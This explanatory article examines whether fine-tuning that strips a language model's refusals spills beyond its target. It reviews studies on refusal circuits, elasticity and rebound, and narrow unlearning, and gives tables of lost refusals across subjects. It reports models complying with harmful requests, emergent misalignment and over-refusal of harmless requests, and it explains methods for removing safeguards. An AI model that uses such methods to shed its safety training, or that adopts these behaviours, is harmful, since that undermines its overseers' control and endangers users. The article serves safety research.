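# Does removing a language model's trained-in refusals by fine-tuning overshoot?

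## What trained-in refusals are, and what counts as overshooting

A refusal is an answer that declines a request, usually because training has led the model to treat the request as harmful. Developers add most of this behaviour late, after the model has learned language and general knowledge, and further training can remove it. Some people remove refusals to misuse a model, but a safety team might do it to find out what the model could do if it always complied, and a company might do it so that its assistant stops turning down harmless questions. The training may change more than intended. Refusals may disappear in every subject instead of one, the model may end up less safe than it was before it was taught to refuse, or traits with no obvious link to refusal, such as honesty and caution, may change. All of these count as overshooting, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

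### How a model comes to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that followed more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, add more questions, or produce something like a forum thread. Alignment training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, answers honestly and declines harmful requests. This assistant is the aligned model, and the base model's behaviour is the baseline.

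During alignment training, developers teach models to refuse in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect requests with example answers, some of them refusals, and train the model to reproduce those answers. In preference training, the model learns from judgments about which answers are better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) converts those judgments into a reward score, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of answers.

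The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the supervised route. The developers of Beam, a language model, combined plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts built to get past refusals) and harmless requests that merely look harmful. In each round they trained a model, searched for prompts that still drew a harmful answer or a needless refusal, and added those prompts to the data. A model given the written safety policy produced the example answers, and a judge model removed the bad ones. The developers then trained Beam on the remaining examples without showing it the policy, so that it had to reason about safety unaided. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the dataset for that stage.

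Preference training can fail to teach a model to refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to do this with DPO in a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. In one attempt, the training metrics were almost perfect, but the model refused none of 16 harmful requests held out for testing. The developers switched to supervised fine-tuning.

Even when refusal training works, its effect may be shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) points out that a base model will already continue refusing if its response begins with "I cannot". Alignment training can therefore succeed by making the opening words of a refusal more likely and changing little else. Human-written training examples almost never show a refusal that starts halfway through a harmful answer. In RLHF, a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever receives a penalty for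 what it would have written after a different opening. If a refusal depends on its first few words, a small change to the weights may be enough to undo it.

Teaching refusals and removing them can use the same operation. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the quantity

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the request, yₜ is the t-th token of the example answer and p is the probability that the model gives to that token. Nothing in the formula refers to requests outside the dataset. Behaviour on those requests changes by whatever amount the shared weights happen to carry over.

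Many fine-tuners use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains an addition to it, giving W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have width eight, B and A together hold about 65,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Removing BA restores the earlier model exactly. While BA is in place, however, it acts on every input, so training few weights doesn't guarantee a narrow change in behaviour.

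### Baselines that already refuse

Several base models refuse some harmful requests without any alignment training, so a model's refusal rate can fall below its pretrained baseline. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) put harmful requests to three models that had only been pretrained. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. In each model, the researchers found a refusal circuit, a sparse set of neurons that can produce refusals by itself, with less than 1% of the parameters. Switching it off nearly eliminated the refusals. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the models' compliance rates rose from 33–48% to 88–91%, far more than when the researchers switched off the same number of neurons at random.

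Web text contains many examples of people declining to help, and recent web text also contains chatbot refusals. Some developers also filter unsafe text out of the pretraining data, or mix in instructions with model answers. The baseline therefore depends on how a model was pretrained. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, reports near-zero refusal in its base checkpoints and finds that models acquire most of their safety during instruction tuning. By contrast, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes base models whose pretraining deliberately included reflection on safety. Attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time on one variant and 1.0% on another, compared with 9.9% on an ordinary base model in the same test.

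A refusal rate is also different from a safety rate, since a base model may not refuse a harmful request but still give a useless answer. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured unsafe answers directly across the released training stages of the open model OLMo 3. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, the rate of unsafe answers was 39.0% for the base model and 3.9% for the final Instruct model. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate to 3.0%, DPO raised it, and reinforcement learning reversed only part of the increase. A sibling model, given different reinforcement learning on general tasks, reached 55.7%, which made it less safe than the base model even though its developers had not tried to remove refusals.

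### Three claims and two measures

One claim about overshooting is that fine-tuning removes refusals beyond the intended subject. For example, a model trained to discuss lock-picking might also begin to help with fraud. Testing this claim means comparing refusal rates before and after fine-tuning in subjects that the training data left out. The test doesn't require a base model, and the claim can be true even if the fine-tuned model remains much safer than its baseline. One reason to take this claim seriously is that removing a direction in a model's internal activations, called the refusal direction, makes the model refuse far less.

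Showing that safety falls below the baseline requires testing the base model with the same prompts and the same judge. The claim could be true within a single subject, even if the effect doesn't spread to others.

Testing whether fine-tuning shifts unrelated dispositions may involve no harmful requests, only questions about traits such as the model's honesty or appetite for risk. The best-known shift of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples becomes broadly harmful. Spillover is any change that the fine-tuning was not meant to make, whether in other refusals or in other traits.

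Two simple measures put the claims on a common scale. Let b be a model's safety score at baseline, a its score after alignment and r its score after someone has removed the refusals. Then

return fraction = (a − r) / (a − b).

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 40% of harmful requests safely at baseline, 95% after alignment and 29% after removal. The return fraction is (95 − 29) / (95 − 40) = 66/55, or 1.2. A value of 1 would mean that removal exactly cancelled the gain from alignment, so the extra 0.2 is a fall below baseline equal to a fifth of that gain. Using unsafe rates gives the same result because both differences change sign. For OLMo 3 Instruct on SORRY-Bench, the gain was 35.1 points, so removal would have to lower the safe-response rate by more than that to count as overshoot in this sense.

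The fraction is misleading when the base model refuses nothing or is already very safe. If the base model refuses nothing, the refusal rate cannot fall below baseline, no matter how far the training goes. The fraction also depends on how much the base model refuses. Suppose the three base models that Yu and colleagues tested all refused 95% of harmful requests after alignment. Losing every refusal would then give a return fraction of about 2.0 for Llama-3-8B and only 1.2 for Mistral-7B, purely because the Llama base model refused more requests. When the base model is already very safe, as in *Beyond Safe Data*, a − b is only about one percentage point, so sampling noise can produce almost any value.

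For breadth and for unrelated traits the measure is

spillover ratio = off-target change / on-target change.

Say a publisher wants a model to write violent fiction, and fine-tuning cuts its refusals of such requests from 90% to 10%. Refusals of requests to help with fraud, which nobody meant to change, also fall, from 92% to 52%. The ratio of unintended to intended change is 40/80, or 0.5. If a score for honesty also dropped by 8 points, its ratio would be 0.1, but comparing ratios across traits is risky because a point of honesty and a point of refusal are different quantities. Comparing ratios for the same trait under two training methods is safer.

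### Forgetting, and behaviour that goes unused

Interference, in which new training disrupts what a neural network has already learned, is one of the oldest known problems with these networks. Its extreme form is catastrophic forgetting. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the 1989 experiment by McCloskey and Cohen that made the problem famous. They trained a small network on the 17 sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then on the sums that involve adding two. Accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People, by contrast, forget a first list of word pairs gradually when they learn a second. The suspected cause of the network's sudden forgetting was that it stores everything in one set of weights, so changing them to learn something new disturbs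 whatever else depends on them.

The oldest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes examples from the earlier training into the new training. When those examples are no longer available, substitutes help. In 1995 Robins fed random inputs to a trained network, recorded its outputs and used those pairs in place of the lost data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that text a language model generates itself can also serve as a substitute, though most of the paper's experiments used very small models.

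Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, protected the weights instead. While the network learns task B, their method minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)².

Here L_B is the loss on the new task, θ*_A,ᵢ is the value of weight i after the old task A, Fᵢ estimates how much that weight matters to task A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the weights that matter most to the old task close to their old values and lets the others move more freely. On a series of image-recognition tasks, a network trained this way learned the new tasks and kept its skill on the old ones. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved much of the old skill but left too little freedom to learn the new one. Anyone who wants to remove refusals in one subject and keep them in the rest faces the same problem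 and can use the same remedies. The refusals set aside for replay are then a retain set.

A model can perform worse at a skill without having lost it. Researchers noticed early on that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it much faster than it had first learned it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) showed the same for refusals. A short fine-tuning lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score, the share of harmful requests it did not comply with, from 100% to 0%. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised the score to about 99%. Ten examples are very unlikely to have taught the model from scratch what harm is, so it must have kept most of what it needed.

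In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured separately how long fine-tuning takes to suppress a behaviour and how long it takes to erase the underlying representation. They trained small models on an artificial grammar, deleted some of its rules and fine-tuned on what remained. The models soon stopped producing the deleted constructions, but their internal representations of them stayed intact for orders of magnitude longer. The researchers explained the difference by varying the learning rate η, the size of each training step. The time to suppress the behaviour scaled as 1/η, as expected if training pushes the weights steadily in one direction, since a steady push moves a weight in proportion to ηt after t steps. The time to lose the representation scaled as 1/η², as expected from accumulated random changes, which move a weight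 only in proportion to η√t. Similarly, a model trained on English and French stopped writing French within a hundred steps of fine-tuning on English alone, but recovered it immediately on retraining as long as the representations were intact.

The loss of access may even reverse by itself. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on new facts about invented people. Its recall of certain old facts collapsed, then partly returned as training continued, although those facts never reappeared in the training data. Early training had shifted all the old representations in a common direction, which made the facts inaccessible but left them intact. Slower changes to individual facts caused the lasting damage.

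These experiments studied facts and grammars rather than refusals, but together with the Llama-2 result they make it likely that brief fine-tuning to remove refusals mostly suppresses them and erases little. A return fraction above 1 would then measure the model's current behavior, but not how much of its earlier training could still be recovered.

### Two ways for a refusal to go wrong

The 99% in the Llama-2 experiment doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Refusal has two error rates: over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines, and harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that it answers in a harmful way. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both in 21 open-weight models, using four benchmarks and more than seven million responses. The following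 results come from OR-Bench, a benchmark built around harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still complied with more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Many over-refusals seem to be reactions to surface wording. For example, when asked how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, Llama-2 replied that it could not explain how to harm any living being.

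Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.032, and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two are effectively independent. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate link remains possible. More importantly, different teams trained these models in different ways. Fine-tuning a single model to refuse less could still easily lower one error rate and raise the other. If the aim is to cut over-refusal, any rise in harmful compliance is the off-target change, and a study that reports only a total refusal rate cannot detect it.

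Harmful compliance is also harder to measure than over-refusal. The audit used two language models as judges. Their over-refusal figures correlated at 0.990, but their harmful-compliance figures correlated at only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark, one judge put harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. One author checked 50 disputed cases by hand and agreed with the first judge in 47 and the second in 41. Those counts add up to more than 50, which is impossible if the judges gave different labels in every case and the author used the same labels, so the check does little to settle which judge to trust. A tenfold gap between judges matters little when removal raises harmful compliance from near zero to 90%, but it could determine whether a model appears to land a few points above or below its baseline.

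## Training a model to be safe and then to be unsafe

The most direct way to test whether a model ends up less safe than its base model is to score the base model's safety, train it to be safe, train the result on unsafe answers, and compare the final score with the first. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, and found that the models with the most safety training ended up the least safe.

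### More safety training, then a steeper fall

The study had two tasks. In one, models learned from BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe answers to users' requests, and a separate scoring model rated the safety of their replies. In the other, models continued film reviews from their first few tokens, and a classifier counted how many continuations were positive; this task had nothing to do with refusals. For each task, the researchers trained copies of a base model on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe or positive examples, then trained them on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite kind.

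Copies with more positive training began the second stage with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues call the general tendency elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound is the fast loss of a trained-in behaviour when training is reversed. They attribute the early drop to rebound and the later levelling off to resistance, because by then the model is close to its pretrained behaviour again.

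A model that starts with a higher score can fall faster simply because it has further to go. Suppose two models score 0.9 and 0.7, and each round of negative training closes half the distance to 0.3. They score 0.6 and 0.5 after one round, and 0.45 and 0.4 after two. The first model loses more in each round but never drops below the second. Ji and colleagues report a more interesting result that needs some further explanation, in which the scores cross and the best-trained models end with the lowest scores.

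They also tested whether a model is easier to train back toward an earlier state than forward to a later one. They fine-tuned a base model on one dataset, saved a copy after each third of the data, and collected each copy's answers to new prompts. Then they trained later copies on earlier copies' answers (backwards) and earlier copies on later copies' answers (forwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. On the safety data, however, six of the nine gaps were smaller than 0.01, with losses between 0.20 and 0.29. Loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so if the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, training backwards would look easier even without any tendency to return. All the copies had already had some fine-tuning, so the test didn't measure a return to the base model.

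### Larger models and longer pretraining

Rebound grew with model size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern with more pretraining when they compared versions of TinyLlama, a small model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Earlier versions, from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens, fitted the trend on the film reviews. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also rebounded on that task.

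These results would be worrying if they carried over to the largest current models, since developers keep increasing both model size and the amount of pretraining. But a larger or longer-pretrained model may simply learn more from each example, whatever the example teaches. Ji and colleagues report that larger models responded more strongly to both positive and negative data, as expected under this simpler explanation. They leave open how elasticity scales with model size and did not track it through a full course of pretraining and alignment.

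### The compression argument

Ji and colleagues use an argument about data compression to explain why the pretrained behaviour should have the advantage. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token that the model expects takes few bits to store. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit at a probability of 1/2 and about ten bits at 1/1,000. Lowering the training loss therefore means compressing the training data into fewer bits.

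The same weights have to compress everything the model has learned from, including both the pretraining text and the much smaller set of alignment examples. With limited capacity, they save the most bits overall by fitting the larger collection well. The researchers compare this to a region that gives resources to its big city before its villages. They then work out what happens when a small third dataset, such as a set of unsafe answers, joins the mix. Up to a constant factor,

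rate of change of fit to alignment data = k × rate of change of fit to pretraining data,

where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. With two trillion tokens of pretraining text and two million tokens of alignment examples, k would be a million.

Their physical analogy is a pair of springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, both springs carry the same force, so

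stiffness₁ × stretch₁ = stiffness₂ × stretch₂.

In the analogy, each dataset is a spring. The size of the dataset is the spring's stiffness, and the stretch is the change in how far the model's output lies from that dataset. If one spring is 100 times as stiff as the other, a pull that stretches it by a millimetre stretches the softer one by ten centimetres. Fine-tuning pulls on both springs, and the alignment spring stretches more because its dataset is smaller.

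The derivation has some large gaps. It treats the model as if it had learned from all three datasets together, but in real fine-tuning the pretraining text is absent and influences the model only through the weights. It also assumes that the new data are scarce compared with the alignment data. That holds for 100 negative examples after 10,000 positive ones, but not for 2,000 after 1,000. The researchers say the main theoretical weakness is their assumption about how probability is spread over possible texts.

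The paper's experiment also seems to conflict with its theorem. Ten times as many safety examples should make the alignment spring stiffer, so the same amount of unsafe data should stretch it less. Yet safety scores fell faster in the models trained on more safety examples. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the theorem concerns how well a model fits text, while the experiment scored the model's replies. Still, the theorem explains the fragility of alignment relative to pretraining much better than it explains why more alignment should make a model more fragile.

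The spring law also doesn't predict a fall below the baseline, because it describes forces in balance and has no momentum to carry the model past its resting point. Peking University's project page for the work gives a variant of the theorem that assumes the new data resemble part of the pretraining text. In that case, the model's fit to the pretraining data improves as its fit to the alignment data worsens, which is a return to the baseline.

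The reversion also depends on which examples are in the fine-tuning dataset, not just how many. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the elasticity account, finds that some examples trigger the reversion much more strongly than others. The strongest triggers are those whose target answers differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted.

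### A fast return from any starting point

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) ran a similar two-stage experiment on newer base models and varied the length of the first stage. For the safety task, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B but left out the Qwen3-8B base model because its released version already includes safety training, so it had no clean baseline to return to. They first gave each model brief, ordinary instruction training so that it could answer requests. They then trained it on safe answers written by another model, and after that on unsafe answers from BeaverTails.

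Safety fell quickly back to the baseline however long the first stage had lasted, so a longer first stage neither protected the models nor left them worse off. The two studies agree that the return is fast but disagree about whether it depends on the amount of earlier training. Differences in design could explain the disagreement. Ji and colleagues changed the number of examples, while Huang and colleagues changed the number of training steps on a fixed pool of 8,192. The safe answers in the later study also came from a single model, which makes them more uniform than the human-written BeaverTails answers. Neither study tested the effect of each difference separately.

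Huang and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training models on harmful or deliberately wrong advice until they showed emergent misalignment, then on correct advice. The rate of misaligned answers dropped within a few steps. With only 44 test prompts, the rates are rough (a true rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points), but the drop was large. Ji and colleagues had seen the same symmetry with film reviews, where models trained first on negative reviews and then on positive ones also rebounded.

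In these experiments, a short course of fine-tuning was easy to undo whether it had made the model safer or less safe. This symmetry counts against interpreting rebound as evidence that a language model is unsafe underneath and safety training merely suppresses the unsafe behaviour. If that were the whole explanation, bad behaviour should be harder to reverse than good behaviour.

### Below the baseline, or only back to it

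Taken literally, Ji and colleagues' paper reports a fall below the baseline. Its plots mark the pretrained model's score with a line, and an early version describes the scores dropping below that line after a small amount of negative training, then declining more slowly. The return fraction, the measure from the previous section, therefore exceeds 1.

But the second stage consisted of unsafe answers or negative reviews, and training on unsafe answers would probably also make a base model with no safety training less safe. Some or all of the fall below the line could therefore come from learning the second-stage examples rather than from undoing the first stage. Separating the two effects would require training a base model directly on the same negative examples. The experiment did not include this comparison, since its smallest first stage had 1,000 positive examples.

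The crossing comes closest to filling this gap. If more safety training leads to a lower final score after identical negative training, the safety training must have contributed to how far the score fell. That would be overshoot in a strong sense. However, Huang and colleagues found no such effect of the first stage, so the evidence for it is one study's result on two fairly small models.

Huang and colleagues found in their own experiment that unsafe training quickly returned models to their starting safety scores. They wanted models back at baseline for a third stage of retraining, so for the safety task they searched step by step for the point at which a model's score came within half a percentage point of its starting value. They did not study whether, or how far, scores would fall below that value if the unsafe training continued.

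They did find that a model can return to its baseline score without returning to its earlier state. At the matched points, where all the models gave safe replies at the baseline rate, they measured the probability Gemma-2-2B assigned to the safe answers from the first stage. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 for the base model, −1.152 for a model given 128 steps of safety training before the reversal, and −1.041 for one given 1,024 steps. Each token of the safe answers was therefore typically about 25% more likely than in the base model after the short first stage, and about 40% more likely after the long one.

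Part of this trace may have little to do with safety. On the film reviews, the corresponding gains were 11% and 13%, so most of the change had appeared by the end of the shortest first stage. Training on negative reviews probably makes positive ones easier to predict because both are film reviews. The larger and steadily growing gain for the safe answers is harder to explain that way. It also fits the results on suppressed refusals and facts, where the behaviour disappeared long before the knowledge did.

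### What the rebound term says

To explain the return, Huang and colleagues derived a formula for how the probability of an aligned answer changes in one step of supervised fine-tuning. The simplest case is a model that answers with a single token, and in which learning one token does not directly affect the others. Let a be the probability that the answer is an aligned one, such as a refusal. Then

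change in a = η · a(1 − a) · (driving term + rebound term),

where η is the size of the training step. The driving term measures whether the training data look more like the model's aligned answers or its non-aligned ones. The rebound term depends only on the model's current output:

rebound term = −a · Q₊ + (1 − a) · Q₋.

Q₊ measures how concentrated the aligned answers are. It is the sum of the squares of their probabilities, after rescaling those probabilities to add up to 1. A model that always refuses in the same way has Q₊ = 1. With five equally likely refusals, Q₊ is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. Q₋ is the same sum for the non-aligned answers.

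Suppose a is 0.9 and Q₋ is 0.2. If the model's refusals are nearly all alike, so that Q₊ is 0.8, the rebound term is −0.72 + 0.02 = −0.70. If its refusals vary, so that Q₊ is 0.2, the term is −0.18 + 0.02 = −0.16. Two models that refuse equally often can therefore differ more than fourfold in how strongly this term works against their refusals. For a misaligned model with a at 0.1, Q₊ at 0.2 and Q₋ at 0.8, the term is +0.70 and favours a return to aligned answers.

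Each training step moves the model's output away from what it currently produces and towards what the data contain. The paper calls the first half the "rebound force" and the second the driving term, so the rebound force acts only as part of a training step. If the data exactly match the model's current output, the two cancel and nothing changes. A model with one stock refusal is vulnerable because nearly all the probability it gives to aligned responses is on that refusal, and a single push away from it can lower that probability.

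The rebound term doesn't include the pretrained baseline. It reaches zero when a · Q₊ equals (1 − a) · Q₋. For Q₊ = 0.8 and Q₋ = 0.2, this happens at a = 0.2, whether the base model refused 5% of harmful requests or 50%. The simple form of the formula therefore explains why refusals can fall quickly, but it doesn't predict whether they will stop at the baseline or fall below it. The end point depends on the training data and on details that the simple form omits.

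The factor a(1 − a) also shrinks as a approaches 1, from 0.09 when a is 0.9 to about 0.01 when a is 0.99. With Q₊ at 0.8 and Q₋ at 0.2, the rebound term contributes about eight times less to the first step for the model that refuses 99% of the time. On this arithmetic, a very thoroughly aligned model's refusal rate should fall slowly at first and faster later, which is not the pattern Ji and colleagues describe.

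The full formula adds up effects over every token of an answer and includes a matrix for how much learning in one context changes the output in another. Huang and colleagues assume that this matrix stays fairly stable during fine-tuning, and they limit the theory to supervised fine-tuning on modest amounts of data. The formula's quantities are too large to measure in a real language model, so they present their experiments only as checks on whether models behave as the theory predicts.

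### Four levels of variety

The clearest such prediction is that a model trained on repetitive refusals should lose them faster. Huang and colleagues tested it by pairing the same harmful requests, from a set called HEx-PHI, with four kinds of safe answer:

| Training data | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed template | One refusal sentence for every request |
| Diversified template | Ten refusal sentences, assigned at random |
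| Standard | Individual safe answers written by Qwen3-8B |
| Style-diversified | The standard answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic and technical |

They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each set, then reversed the training in one of two ways. They trained some models on unsafe answers to the harmful requests and others on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers not specifically related to safety.

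Models trained on more varied safe answers became safer in the first stage, although a single fixed sentence might seem easier to learn. In the second stage, models trained on less varied answers lost safety faster. The researchers compared them at equal safety rates, so differences in starting safety do not explain this result. The pattern held in both models and under both kinds of reversal, on average over three runs.

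The result fits the rebound term well, but the four datasets differ in more than variety. A stock refusal is one short sentence, while the answers written by Qwen3-8B address the particular request and may explain what is wrong with it. Such answers could persist longer in a model because they tie the refusal to the content of the request. The comparison between one refusal sentence and ten is the cleanest because only the wording changes. The researchers also tested safety on the same HEx-PHI requests they had used for training, so the experiment provides little evidence about how variety affects refusals of unfamiliar requests.

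The Alpaca reversal could have provided the cleanest evidence of overshoot in either study. Alpaca's examples don't teach unsafe answers, so a fall below the baseline would be hard to attribute to their content. Huang and colleagues report that safety declined, and declined faster after narrow training, but they don't report a fall below the baseline. They intended this condition to isolate the rebound term, reasoning that unrelated data should push the model in no particular direction. But the models had already seen Alpaca during their initial instruction training, and the paper's third-stage results show that models adapt faster to data they have seen before. Some of the decline may therefore have been a return to what the models had learned from Alpaca earlier. An instruction dataset they had never seen would have made a better test.

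## Removing refusals in one subject and watching the others

Training a model on unsafe answers removes its refusals but also teaches it to give such answers, and the two effects are hard to separate. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, removed refusals without showing the models any harmful answers. They targeted either cybersecurity or safety, then tested the models in seven subjects. In one of their two models, removing cybersecurity refusals also weakened safety refusals but left most other subjects nearly unchanged. Removing safety refusals did far wider damage in both models.

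Some developers want a model to refuse less in only one subject. Security researchers, for example, need a model that will help them attack software they have permission to test. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests in an internal evaluation, compared with 1.5% for the standard model. OpenAI announced a successor, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, in November 2026. Anyone building such a model by removing refusals would need to know whether it still refuses requests in other subjects.

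### Training against a model's own refusals

Mushtaq and colleagues used two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, already trained to follow instructions and refuse. They collected each model's own refusals in the target subject and trained the model to make those refusals less probable. This is a form of unlearning, or training a model to lose something it has learned. For comparison, they gave other copies ordinary supervised fine-tuning on compliant answers.

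The unlearning objective penalises certain answers without specifying what should replace them. When the researchers used LoRA to unlearn safety refusals in Qwen, the model kept refusing, but sometimes in computer code. Asked about walking off the side of an apartment block, it wrote a short function that always returned "False". Asked about putting a fork in a wall socket, it produced a web server's "Forbidden" error page. The training had made the usual wording less likely but left the model's tendency to refuse largely in place. When the researchers trained all of Qwen's weights instead, it refused less often.

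These examples also show how broad the safety category was. Before unlearning, Qwen answered both questions with a firm no and an explanation of the danger, which is good advice as well as a refusal. If the training set contained many such answers, unlearning partly trained the model not to give sensible warnings.

A language model graded the responses. In five of the subjects, the score is the share of responses it counted as refusals, including harmless answers to harmful requests. For bias and toxicity, the score is the share of responses it judged free of bias or toxicity. Mushtaq and colleagues used this second rule because a good response to those prompts often says that the answer is unclear, and the ordinary refusal test tended to miss such responses.

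### A narrow target and a broad one

The table shows percentage scores before and after unlearning. Higher scores mean more refusals, except in the bias and toxicity rows, where they mean more unbiased and non-toxic responses.

| Subject tested | Mistral, aligned | Mistral, cybersecurity target | Mistral, safety target | Qwen, aligned | Qwen, cybersecurity target | Qwen, safety target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
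| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 36.6 | 98 | 91 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 | 32 | 32 | 25 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35 | 24.6 | 7 |

When the researchers targeted cybersecurity in Mistral, its cybersecurity score fell by 61 points, its safety score fell by 30, and its bias score changed by only 2. The spillover ratio, which is the unintended change divided by the intended one, was therefore about 0.5 for safety and 0.03 for bias. When they targeted safety, the safety, bias and cybersecurity scores each fell by 57 points, giving ratios of about 1.0. The intended changes were similar in size, so a stronger intervention doesn't explain the wider spillover.

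The ratio understates the damage in subjects where the model refused little to begin with. Mistral's privacy score started at 28, so it could not fall by more than 28 points. It fell by 18.5, which gives a ratio of only 0.3, but Mistral had lost two-thirds of its privacy refusals. It also lost 85% of its refusals on cybersecurity and 64% on medical and legal requests. All three losses are larger than the 61% it lost on safety, the subject the unlearning targeted.

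The contrast between the two targets was sharper in Qwen. Unlearning cybersecurity refusals lowered its cybersecurity score by 83 points and its safety score by only 7, a ratio of 0.08. Unlearning safety refusals lowered its cybersecurity score about as much as its safety score (a ratio of 1.0) and its bias score about half as much (0.5). Part of this contrast may come from the training method, since the researchers used LoRA for the cybersecurity target but trained every weight for the safety target. Mistral gives a fairer comparison because they used LoRA for both targets.

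The paper reports one score per condition, without error bars, so small differences between these scores may be noise. If the safety test had about 100 prompts, which would explain the whole-number scores, Qwen's drop from 98 to 91 would have a standard error of about three points. Noise of that size could not plausibly explain Mistral's 30-point drop or the 57-point drops.

The effects of ordinary fine-tuning spread in much the same way. In Mistral, the ratio for safety was 0.3 when the target was cybersecurity, and the ratio for bias was 0.8 when the target was safety. The loss of refusals can therefore spread to other subjects whether or not the training data contain harmful answers. The unlearning runs used no harmful answers, which also rules out the explanation that the loss spread simply because the model learned to imitate harmful text.

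The breadth of the safety data may explain much of the difference between the targets. The cybersecurity requests came from a specialised collection, while the safety requests came from several general collections of harmful prompts. The researchers had another language model sort those prompts by subject and kept the ones it labelled as physical safety. They acknowledge that such collections overlap with other subjects. If some requests were mislabelled, part of the apparent spillover would be a direct effect of the training. For Mistral, the two training sets were about the same size, so the number of examples can't explain the difference.

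The amount of training also matters. During Qwen's safety unlearning, the researchers tracked how far the model's probabilities for the first token of a response had moved from those of the aligned model. The first token is informative because refusals often depend on their opening words. The gap widened in the untargeted subjects as training continued, so each ratio reflects the point at which the researchers stopped, and a longer run could have produced a different one.

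### What the usual checks would miss

A developer who checked only the model's general knowledge would probably have noticed nothing wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, Mistral scored 59.1% before unlearning and 58.0% after losing its safety refusals. Qwen went from 71.7% to 71.5%, even though its cybersecurity score had fallen by 80 points. The clear exception was ordinary fine-tuning on the safety target, which lowered Qwen's MMLU score to 65.5%.

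This stability is partly due to the design, because the researchers used MMLU scores when choosing which saved version of a model to evaluate. They were looking for versions that had lost refusals but kept their knowledge, so the results show that such versions exist, not that every attempt would produce one. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, tried to remove cybersecurity refusals from 24 models by a different method. They found that the change stayed mostly within cybersecurity in a few models and spread widely in others, while MMLU scores barely changed in any of them.

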